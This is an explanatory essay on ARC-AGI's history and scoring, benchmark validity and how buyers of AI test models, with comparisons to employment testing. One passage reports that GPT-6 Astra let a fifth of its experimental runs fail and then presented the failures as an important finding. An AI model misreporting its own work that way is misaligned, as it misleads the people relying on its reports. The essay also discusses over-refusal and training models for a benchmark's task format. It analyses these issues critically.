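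A separate proposal would end the duty to keep validation documents and records of selection by race, sex and ethnicity, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. This may matter as much as the loss of the Guidelines, because without selection records nobody could have calculated that the railway accepted 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another.

None of this changes Title VII, and only Congress can repeal the three steps it enacted in 1991. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the June opinion binds the EEOC but not the courts. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue, and some of those agencies are becoming stricter. An employer that stops validating its tests because the federal government has lost interest could still lose a lawsuit brought by a rejected applicant.

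Ogletree Deakins advises employers to keep their validation records. If the EEOC withdraws the Guidelines, employers will still have to show that a challenged test is job-related, but will no longer have an official method for doing so. Judges may keep using the old principles or turn to the professional *Standards*.

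## A case in AI: how ARC-AGI went from a research test to an industry score

AI models do not need the protection that Title VII gives people who take tests, but a misleading benchmark score can harm anyone who relies on it. The history of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is rather like that of Raven's matrices. The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC in 2019 alongside a theory of intelligence, much as Raven had based his puzzles on Spearman's theory. The benchmark's organisers now call it ARC-AGI. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, by which Chollet means a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. By 2025, four leading AI companies were reporting ARC-AGI scores for their new models.

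### Chollet's theory of intelligence

AI researchers had often measured progress by skill at one task, such as the board game Go. Chollet thought this revealed little about intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill with built-in knowledge or more training data, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains. (ARC Prize is the non-profit foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up in 2024 to run the benchmark.) In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a learning system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks that are new to it.

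Suppose two programs each solve 30 of 40 puzzles, but the first has practised on a million similar puzzles and the second on ten. The second is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The meaning of a score therefore depends on how much the test-taker has practised. Psychologists have the same worry about job applicants, but applicants practise on far fewer puzzles than a program can.

Chollet also thought that comparing two systems makes sense only if they start with similar knowledge. ARC tasks therefore require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, basic concepts that children usually acquire before age four. Examples are counting, simple geometry and the idea that an object holds together as it moves. The tasks contain no words, because reading them would require knowing a language. ARC Prize says the benchmark measures fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new problems)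 rather than accumulated knowledge. This is close to Spearman's distinction between eductive and reproductive ability.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of it. A benchmark could measure efficient learning well even if that definition of intelligence is too narrow, provided the tasks are new to whoever takes it.

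### One task, step by step

An ARC task shows a few pairs of grids, usually about three. The same rule turns each input grid into its output grid. The test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new input. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell can be one of ten colours. The invented task below is much smaller, and a dash marks an empty cell.

| Row | Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | Test input |
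|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | blue, –, – | –, –, – | –, –, green | –, –, – | green, –, red |
| Middle | –, red, – | –, –, – | blue, –, – | –, –, green | –, –, blue |
| Bottom | –, –, – | blue, red, – | –, –, red | blue, –, red | –, yellow, – |

The first example fits several rules. Coloured cells might fall to the bottom, or blue might always move down two rows and red one row. In the second example, blue moves down only one row and red stays where it is, so the distances are not fixed. Green stops in the middle row, on top of the red cell. The simplest rule that fits both examples is that coloured cells fall until they reach the bottom or land on another coloured cell.

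In the test grid, green falls to the bottom left and yellow stays where it is. Blue falls to the bottom right, and red lands on top of it. The answer therefore has an empty top row, a middle row that is empty except for red on the right, and a bottom row of green, yellow and blue.

As in Raven's test, ARC test-takers have to find a relation that nobody has pointed out and then use it. But they have to build the whole output grid instead of choosing from printed answers. Even a grid of nine cells can have a billion different colourings, and ARC allows only two attempts, so a random guess will almost never be right. Unlike the answers that Royal Air Force recruits drew, an ARC grid is easy to score, because a computer can check it cell by cell.

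The rules also differ. Matrices items reuse a small set of rules, but Chollet meant each ARC task to have its own, so that nobody could prepare for it. This is necessary under his theory because a test-taker who already knows the rule is using an existing skill rather than acquiring a new one.

People find the original tasks easy and take about 30 seconds per task on average. Two people who tried the private evaluation tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent, but two people are too few to serve as a reference group. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a larger study, in which 316 people attempted the 400 public evaluation tasks.

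### From competitions to model cards

ARC first became a contest in 2020, when 913 teams competed for $20,000 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The winner solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper for the benchmark's third version. Much of that score reflected the programmer's skill in anticipating useful operations, which Chollet had wanted to exclude.

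ARC Prize ran a much larger competition in 2024, with over $1 million in prizes. The best result, 53.5 per cent, came from a method that briefly retrains the model on each task's examples before it answers. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules. People need about 300 seconds for each task. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's competition and that the best entry scored 24 per cent.

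The winning entry cost only $0.20 a task, and more expensive systems scored higher. By December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a task, according to ARC Prize (2025). A harness from the company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31 to 54 per cent, but also the cost, from $0.81 to about $30 a task.

In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores in model cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's abilities and risks. Chollet and colleagues believe this made ARC-AGI an industry standard, an outcome they had encouraged. The ARC Prize foundation says in its testing policy that it provides data to "guide industry decisions about research, safety, and policy", and it offers companies a badge to display beside verified scores.

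ARC Prize's accounts, however, show only that companies published ARC-AGI scores in model cards. A customer might choose a model because of its score, but the accounts don't identify any buyer who did, so they don't show that the scores were used for selection in the way test scores are used in hiring.

### Knowledge-dependent overfitting

ARC Prize keeps many of the tasks secret so that they will be new to the models it tests. It tests commercial models, which run on the companies' own computers, with a "semi-private" set and requires the companies not to retain the data. It uses a fully private set to decide the competitions. It also compares each model's scores on public and hidden tasks, because a model that has memorised the public ones should do worse on the hidden ones. Three outside academics review its methods.

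These precautions guard against memorised answers, but they don't stop a company from preparing for the type of task. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that this was happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Overfitting usually means learning the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers, but they described a form that depends on a model's knowledge of the whole domain. If the public and private tasks are similar enough, a model trained on a lot of public material can do well on hidden tasks it has never seen.

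The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a company could do this deliberately. It would have a model invent and solve tasks in the ARC style, check the answers with a program, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. After millions of such tasks, most hidden test tasks would resemble one the model had already trained on. Comparing public and hidden scores would probably not reveal such training, since it should raise both.

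The main evidence comes from ARC Prize's test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC grids as numbers, and the colours are a convention for displaying them to people. The test instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those numbers.

This is strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but much weaker evidence that the training explains the score. The public tasks had been online since 2019, so a model could have learned the colours from ordinary web pages without training on any similar tasks. Chollet and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional, and that they "cannot precisely quantify the magnitude of this effect".

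A company could measure how ARC-like training material affects a model's score by training two otherwise identical models, one without that material. An outsider could at least give a model the same tasks with unfamiliar symbols in place of the numbers and see how far its score fell.

### ARC-AGI-3 and what its percentages mean

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaced the fixed puzzles with 135 small games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The designers made the hidden games different from the 25 public ones so that training on games similar to the public ones would help less.

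The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize divides a human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squares the result, with a small allowance for models that beat the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 earns 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes 100 earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

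A score of 25 per cent could therefore mean that a model finished every game in twice as many actions as the baseline. A model that matched the human rate but completed only the first, deliberately easy level of every five-level game would score 6.7 per cent. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5 per cent, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent.

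ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but it kept only games that at least two of the ten people who tried them could finish. The baseline for a level comes only from people who completed it, so it leaves out anyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48 per cent on the public games.

The launch paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones, which fits the launch paper's description. The contradiction matters because ARC Prize can't interpret a gap between public and hidden scores without knowing what gap to expect.

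### One model, two harnesses

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why models did so badly. The models often noticed what an action did but could not turn this into a general rule. They mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Frogger. After completing a level, they often failed to use what they should have learned from it.

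OpenAI blamed the harness for much of this. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

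OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the private reasoning, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general settings available to every customer but not harnesses made to solve the benchmark.

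Tailored harnesses can be very effective. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. But such harnesses may work only on some games. ARC Prize found that one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

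In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra in two ways. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide which notes to carry forward. The "provider adapter" uses the company's own memory features, which for Astra meant keeping its private reasoning and summarising long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games at each setting for how much the model reasons:

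| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at the lowest effort with the adapter than at maximum effort without it. Oddly, the model's score in the standard column was twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize's policy is to publish a single run rather than an average of several, so readers can't tell whether this is chance. A psychologist would want to know the test's reliability before making much of a difference of a few points between models.

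Astra's score of 62.7 per cent can be used to compare it with other companies' models tested under the same conditions. It does not show the most Astra can do, because the harness deletes a model's earlier reasoning, which puts a model trained to rely on that reasoning at a disadvantage. The wartime time limit put careful recruits at a similar disadvantage.

The 99.9 per cent supports a different claim, that Astra can master these games about as efficiently as people when it has the memory features OpenAI built for it. This figure is more relevant to someone who will use the model with those features, but it can't be compared with another model's score under the standard harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that news coverage, including her own outlet's, soon compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard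 harness. A fair comparison would have used Astra's score under that harness, 62.7 per cent.

Constantin's headline overcorrects, though. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 per cent with similar memory settings, admittedly on the public games, so Astra itself must account for much of the difference. Neither score shows that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize declined to claim this, pointing out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

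### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 competitions on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25 per cent, compared with 24 per cent the previous year, and that four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent.

Among commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter but 70.3 per cent under the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 per cent respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score under the standard harness, 81.2 per cent, but Faisal gives no adapter score for it. The choice of harness may therefore affect which company can say it has the best model.

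### Better reasoning or better preparation?

Scores may have risen because models have become better at the reasoning Chollet wanted to measure, or because companies have become better at preparing models for the test's format.

There is good evidence of real improvement. The launch paper reports that language models that answer without first reasoning step by step still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. These models learn from much the same web as the reasoning models, so having seen ARC material there can't by itself explain the reasoning models' high scores. Between July and September, OpenAI's best score on the semi-private games rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent under the standard harness, so a change of harness can't explain the rise.

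Astra also played efficiently. With the adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. A program that tried moves blindly would need far more. ARC Prize had wrongly expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

But a very narrow system can also score high. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. With 7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), it is far too small to hold a conversation or write software. Competitors may also prepare openly for the test, and the 2025 winners made heavy use of artificially generated training data. The jump from 24 to 91 per cent therefore partly reflects how much people have learned about building systems for this kind of puzzle.

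Scores fell to under 1 per cent at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, but a model could have reasoned as well as before and still scored much lower. The new games also required memory over many moves, which the harness restricted, and the scoring penalised inefficiency heavily. The fall therefore does not prove that the earlier scores came from preparation.

Preparation probably contributed to the scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but nobody has measured by how much. Real improvement better explains most of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, because its hidden games were designed to differ from the public ones. Companies could still have trained models on many similar invented games, but neither OpenAI's article nor ARC Prize's article reports that OpenAI did this with Astra.

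The two explanations can both be true of the same training. As with Gulliksen's coached pupils, the higher score reflects a real gain only if practice on puzzles also makes a model better at unfamiliar work of other kinds. *PotARCin* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether a model that has found a task's rule can reuse it in closely related problems. ARC Prize is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, according to Faisal. Its first scores may be more informative than later ones, because companies will not yet have had examples to train on.

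## AI benchmarks in buying and deployment decisions

In its accounts, ARC Prize names companies that published ARC-AGI scores, but no customer who relied on one. The evidence on how buyers use benchmarks in general is better, though most of it comes from interviews and official announcements. Researchers have begun to check whether benchmark scores agree with one another, and whether the models that score highest can do the work buyers want done.

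### What buyers do with scores

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Amelia Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used benchmarks in their work or had decided against using them. The interviewees generally took a higher score as a sign that one model was better than another, but disagreed about whether that was enough to act on. Academics mostly found public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress. People who worked on products or policy often found benchmarks inadequate for real decisions, even some made in-house for a specific task. A researcher may only need to know that this year's models beat last year's, but that isn't enough for a product manager who has to know whether a model can handle requests from her company's customers.

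The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles procurement for US federal agencies, runs a platform called USAi where government staff can use chatbots, code generators and document summarisers at no cost to their agency. GSA presents it as a way for agencies to compare AI systems before deciding what to buy.

In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop methods for evaluating models in USAi users' everyday work. GSA and CAISI also plan guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA adds that CAISI will help it "select and interpret benchmarks", and that other agencies will get checklists for their own assessments.

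Combining benchmarks with trials in an agency's own work is sensible, but outsiders can't yet tell how much weight each will carry. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that GSA did not answer questions about its current evaluation practices, its scoring rubric or whether it would publish results. A draft contract clause would let the government test products for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Each of these terms needs a definition before scores for it can be interpreted.

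American cities and counties that buy AI products often depend on what the seller tells them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, has a form called the AI FactSheet, with 23 open questions, including how the vendor tested its product and how well the product performed. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 vendors and public officials and analysed 39 completed forms. Officials wanted the forms to help them check products and assess risks, but vendors often treated them as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. The answers often lacked the detail about design and testing that buyers need. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers.

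Vendors have understandable reasons to withhold information, including legal risk and the possibility that competitors will read the form. But a vendor can also run ten benchmarks and report only the four that make its product look good. Kuehnert and colleagues still find the forms useful for starting a conversation, provided that independent or hands-on testing follows.

In the European Union, benchmarks can also affect a developer's legal duties. Under the AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators can assess with benchmarks among other methods. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate other models, and must consider criteria that include their benchmark results, size, training data and number of users. The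 developer of a designated model has to test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers that hope to avoid these duties would therefore prefer low benchmark scores, even though high scores help them advertise their models.

### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

A buyer who reads a table of scores can easily commit Vernon and Parry's naming fallacy by assuming that a benchmark called "reasoning" or "safety" measures the quality she needs. In *Measuring what matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues, with the help of 29 expert reviewers, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. About half set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and agreed definition of it. Only about 16 per cent came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

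Without such estimates, buyers may act on differences that mean nothing. Suppose two models get 82 and 85 per cent on a benchmark of 500 questions. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. (The comparison is somewhat more precise if both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones.)

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks' labels were accurate. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 were labelled as measures of a capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, and 39 as measures of an aspect of safety, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers grouped benchmarks with similar labels, then checked whether those in the same group ranked the models in a similar order and whether these rankings differed from the rankings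 in other groups. Cronbach and Meehl had applied the same logic to their imaginary test of anxiety.

The main analysis left out eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best models scored barely higher than the middling ones. Scores on the other four depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. An earlier study had also tested three of the 53 models on these four, but showed them some examples first. The two studies' rankings of the three models had an average correlation of only 0.25, compared with 0.74 on ten other benchmarks. Both figures are rough because three models can be ranked in only six ways, but they suggest that a small change in procedure can reorder the candidates.

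Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. Many pairs of bias benchmarks had correlations near zero or negative, as did many pairs for refusal and for detecting unsafe content. A buyer looking for the least biased model could therefore get a different answer from each bias benchmark. Bias may cover several largely unrelated things, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. A buyer still has to decide which of those things matters to her before a score can help.

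BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, seems to measure something other than bias. Models read short social scenes, such as one in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and answer questions such as which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it has absorbed a stereotype, or because it reasons badly about what the passage implies. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ is often the only bias result in a commercial release, so a buyer may mistake a gain in reasoning for a gain in fairness.

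The format of a benchmark also mattered. Some use multiple-choice questions, some compare a written answer with a key, and some have another AI model judge the answer. When the researchers considered label and format together, a shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared label did. A bank that wants a chatbot to write to customers should therefore be wary of multiple-choice results, whatever the benchmark's label.

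### The case for a general score as a first filter

Among the capability benchmarks, by contrast, scores on those labelled "reasoning" agreed with scores on those labelled "knowledge" about as closely as they agreed with one another. Only summarisation was distinct from the other benchmarks. Spearman inferred g, a general factor of intelligence, from a similar pattern in people's test scores.

Desai and colleagues also looked for this pattern in individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and used two statistical models to predict whether each hidden answer was right. One gave each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. The researchers measured accuracy by how often the predictions ranked a right answer above a wrong one. Using two abilities instead of one improved accuracy by only 0.011 for reasoning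 and knowledge, compared with 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal, where AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do badly on the other.

These results are evidence against the labels, but they support the use of general scores. If most capability benchmarks reflect the same broad ability, an average over many of them should show fairly well which models are weak at almost everything, and a buyer can rule those out without further testing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows AI progress, publishes such an average as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue similarly about three newer benchmarks built from realistic office and freelance tasks. They expect models that improve on these benchmarks to become more useful in practice, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that a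 model could take over a whole job.

A common factor among models need not have the same cause as g in people. Developers have made newer and larger models better at most things at once, which would produce a common factor even if reasoning and knowledge depended on different parts of a model. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate this general ability from more specific ones. The cause hardly matters to a buyer who only wants to shorten a list of models, but it matters more to someone who wants to predict how a model will do at a kind of work nobody has tested.

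The filter also becomes less useful as the list gets shorter. The downloadable models in the 2026 study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and across such a range almost any sensible test will separate strong models from weak ones. Suppose that across 50 models of all sizes, a benchmark correlates at 0.80 with how well the models do a buyer's work. If the scores on her shortlist are spread a third as widely, range restriction reduces the correlation among those models to about 0.41. The benchmark can help her cut the list from 50 models to five, but it is much less useful for choosing among the five.

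Specific strengths also matter more among the top models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the Epoch index. On software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 was three points ahead, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A company choosing a programming assistant by the overall index alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order, judging by the more relevant scores.

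Screening models by general capability is a poor way to find safe ones. A model that refuses more harmful requests also tends to refuse more harmless ones, so a buyer has to weigh the risk of harmful answers against that of needless refusals. A hospital and a children's homework service would reasonably decide differently.

### Leading models at one employer's work

Epoch has also tested the models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October 2026 trial of six models on 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of new studies. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

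In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye explain that Epoch could safely hand over a task only if a model met 100 per cent of its requirements, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

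A model that scores 65 per cent may complete far fewer than 65 per cent of whole tasks. If a task has ten requirements and the model meets each one with a probability of 0.65, it meets all ten only about 1 per cent of the time. With a probability of 0.95, it would still miss at least one requirement in about four tasks out of ten. This calculation assumes that the requirements are independent, but real ones are not, and some matter more than others. Hong and colleagues also warn that the models may have earned their points on the easier items.

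Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees. The six included the two models named in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's own index.

Despite this result, the index may rank models well. The two leaders of the October trial were also at or near the top of the index at the time, and the models that anyone can download struggled even with well-defined tasks. But the index only compares models with one another, so the best model on it may be unfit for a particular job.

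The trial is limited evidence for other employers because Epoch's work is unusual and, with only one attempt at each of eleven tasks, luck could have greatly affected the results. Unlike a new employee, the models also got no comments on a first draft, so the trial tested whether a model could replace a person without supervision. To learn whether a model saves staff time, a manager would need to measure how long their work takes with it, including finding and correcting its mistakes.

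The results can also change quickly. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, which it could do because it had tested the step itself.

### A local test of fraud detection

Few companies can put as much effort into evaluation as Epoch, but a test for a narrow job can take very little. Nigerian banks and payment companies use AI models to sort genuine messages from fraudulent ones, and 87.5 per cent of the country's financial technology firms use AI against fraud. In March 2026 the central bank ordered financial institutions to install automated systems against money laundering. It required audits after installation but did not specify a test before purchase.

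Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026), in *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, point out that the usual safety benchmarks contain nothing like a Nigerian bank alert. They wrote 150 messages, of which 66 were safe, 58 were scams and 26 were suspicious but not clearly fraudulent. The safe ones imitated alerts from real Nigerian banks and payment companies. The scams covered eight kinds of fraud, including fake job offers and attempts to take over a customer's phone number. Six commercial models labelled every message under three sets of instructions. The study also tested whether the models would write scams. In total, it used 5,580 responses and cost less than $2.50 in fees.

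With no instructions, Mistral Small flagged 84.8 per cent of the safe messages as suspicious or fraudulent, and GPT-4o mini flagged 81.8 per cent. General instructions to behave responsibly roughly halved these rates. Instructions that named Nigerian institutions and explained local fraud patterns did not lower them further, and both models still flagged 48.5 per cent. With the same local instructions, however, Llama 3.3 70B flagged only 6.1 per cent and Grok 3 Mini 9.1 per cent. Buyers therefore have to test a model with the instructions they intend to use.

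All six models are older, so the figures don't show which model a bank should buy in December 2026. They illustrate how a company can use test results to make a decision. Llama and Grok had the lowest false-alarm rates, but one missed far more scams than the other. To compare them, the company needs to know how common scams are among its real messages and how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

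Suppose 2 per cent of the messages are scams, a false alarm costs $2 in staff time, and a missed scam costs $50. These three figures are invented, because the study did not estimate costs. The table applies the measured error rates to 10,000 messages.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Safe messages flagged in the test | 4 of 66 | 6 of 66 |
| Scams missed in the test | 15 of 58 | 2 of 58 |
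| Expected false alarms in 10,000 messages | 594 | 891 |
| Expected missed scams in 10,000 messages | 52 | 7 |
| Expected cost | $3,800 | $2,100 |

Grok is the better choice on these assumptions, although it raises one and a half times as many false alarms as Llama. Llama would be cheaper only if a missed scam cost less than about $13. With no filter, the 200 scams would cost $10,000. A model that flagged 48.5 per cent of safe messages would cost about $9,500 in false alarms, so it would save only about $500 even if it caught every scam.

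The share of scams matters as much as the costs. Almost half of the test messages were scams, excluding the suspicious ones. This share is useful for measuring how many scams a model misses, but it is far higher than a bank would see. If 2 per cent of messages were scams, fewer than one in five of the messages that Grok flagged would be scams. Staff who know only that the model did well in the test may not expect this.

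False alarms can be expensive in other settings too. Uduimoh and colleagues cite a British government algorithm that marked more than 200,000 housing benefit claims as high risk over three years. Two-thirds proved legitimate, and checking those cost about £4.4 million, or roughly £33 each.

Llama and Grok differed by only two false alarms out of 66, which could easily be sampling error. But Llama missed 15 scams and Grok missed 2, a difference much too large to be chance. The company can therefore be fairly confident that Grok misses fewer scams, but it should not assume that Grok raises more false alarms.

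The weakest part of the test is its criterion. The bank cares about money lost to fraud and customers wrongly turned away, but the study had to use labels instead. The lead researcher labelled the messages, an expert in Nigerian financial security reviewed them, and the two rounds of review led to 24 corrections. Nobody measured how well two people labelling the messages independently would agree. The researchers also wrote both the messages and the local instructions, which may have made the instructions look more effective than they would be on real messages. All the messages were in English, although Nigerian scams also circulate in Pidgin.

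A bank could avoid most of these problems by testing with its own past messages, since it already knows which ones led to confirmed fraud. It should write its instructions using one set of messages and test them on a separate set. This would cost far more than $2.50, because somebody has to collect the messages, remove customers' details and check the labels. The fees for running the models would be a small part of the total.

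### How far the comparison with people goes

The railway never learned how its rejected applicants would have performed, but a bank can give all six models the same messages, including the five it will not buy. Buyers of AI models can therefore often get an unselected comparison group, which employers rarely can, and a buyer who has one does not need to correct for range restriction.

The buyer also has less need for a validity coefficient. Employers use a test's correlation with job performance because they can't try out every applicant, but a buyer who can try every model on the job can compare the results directly. She would also struggle to estimate the correlation well. With six models, it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and that assumes the models are unrelated. Several may come from the same company or have been trained on much the same text. Desai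 and colleagues allowed for this by treating models of the same family as a cluster, which left them with 31 families instead of 53 separate cases.

Models are also easier to test repeatedly than people. A person who takes a test twice remembers some of it, but a model normally starts afresh each time, so a buyer can average several runs. Averaging reduces the effect of chance on the model's answers, but not on the choice of questions. A model that labels 90 per cent of 150 messages correctly has a margin of error of about five percentage points, because a different 150 might have been harder. Running the same messages a hundred more times would hardly reduce that margin, but adding a few hundred new messages would.

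Coaching, however, is a bigger problem with models than with people, because a company can train a model on so many tasks like those in a public benchmark. One way to check for it is to test the model on something too new to appear much in its training data. When Epoch found that leading models had become good at Slay the Spire, a strategy game nearly ten years old, it also had them play the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that, at the hardest setting of each game, GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent of its games of the original and 35 per cent of its games of the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but the model clearly did not depend only on what it had read about the old game. A bank's private messages offer similar protection, as long as the model's provider does not keep them for training.

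A validation study of people can stay useful for years if the job changes little, but a study of AI models may be out of date within weeks. Epoch had to test new versions of both leading models a month after its first trial. The buyer should therefore keep her test and run it again whenever the provider changes the model or she changes the instructions or tools around it. She will also need to replace some of the messages from time to time, because fraudsters change their methods.

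The comparison with people is most misleading when a buyer reads a model's score as she would read a person's. An employer can reasonably assume that an applicant who can design an experiment would also notice if a fifth of his data were missing for a trivial reason, because these abilities usually go together in people. GPT-6 Astra planned and ran an experiment but did not notice this problem in its own data. The common factor among benchmarks is evidence of which abilities go together in models, but only for those the benchmarks cover. A buyer should test separately for the ordinary competence she would take for granted in a person.

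Replacing staff with a single model can also make a mistake more widespread. Suppose a bank has 20 clerks who check messages, and one of them wrongly believes that a certain payment company's alerts are fake. About one in 20 of those alerts will be misjudged, and a colleague may notice. If the bank replaces the clerks with a model that makes the same mistake, all of those alerts will be misjudged. An average error rate can hide this, so the bank should also look at the results for each institution, language and type of customer.

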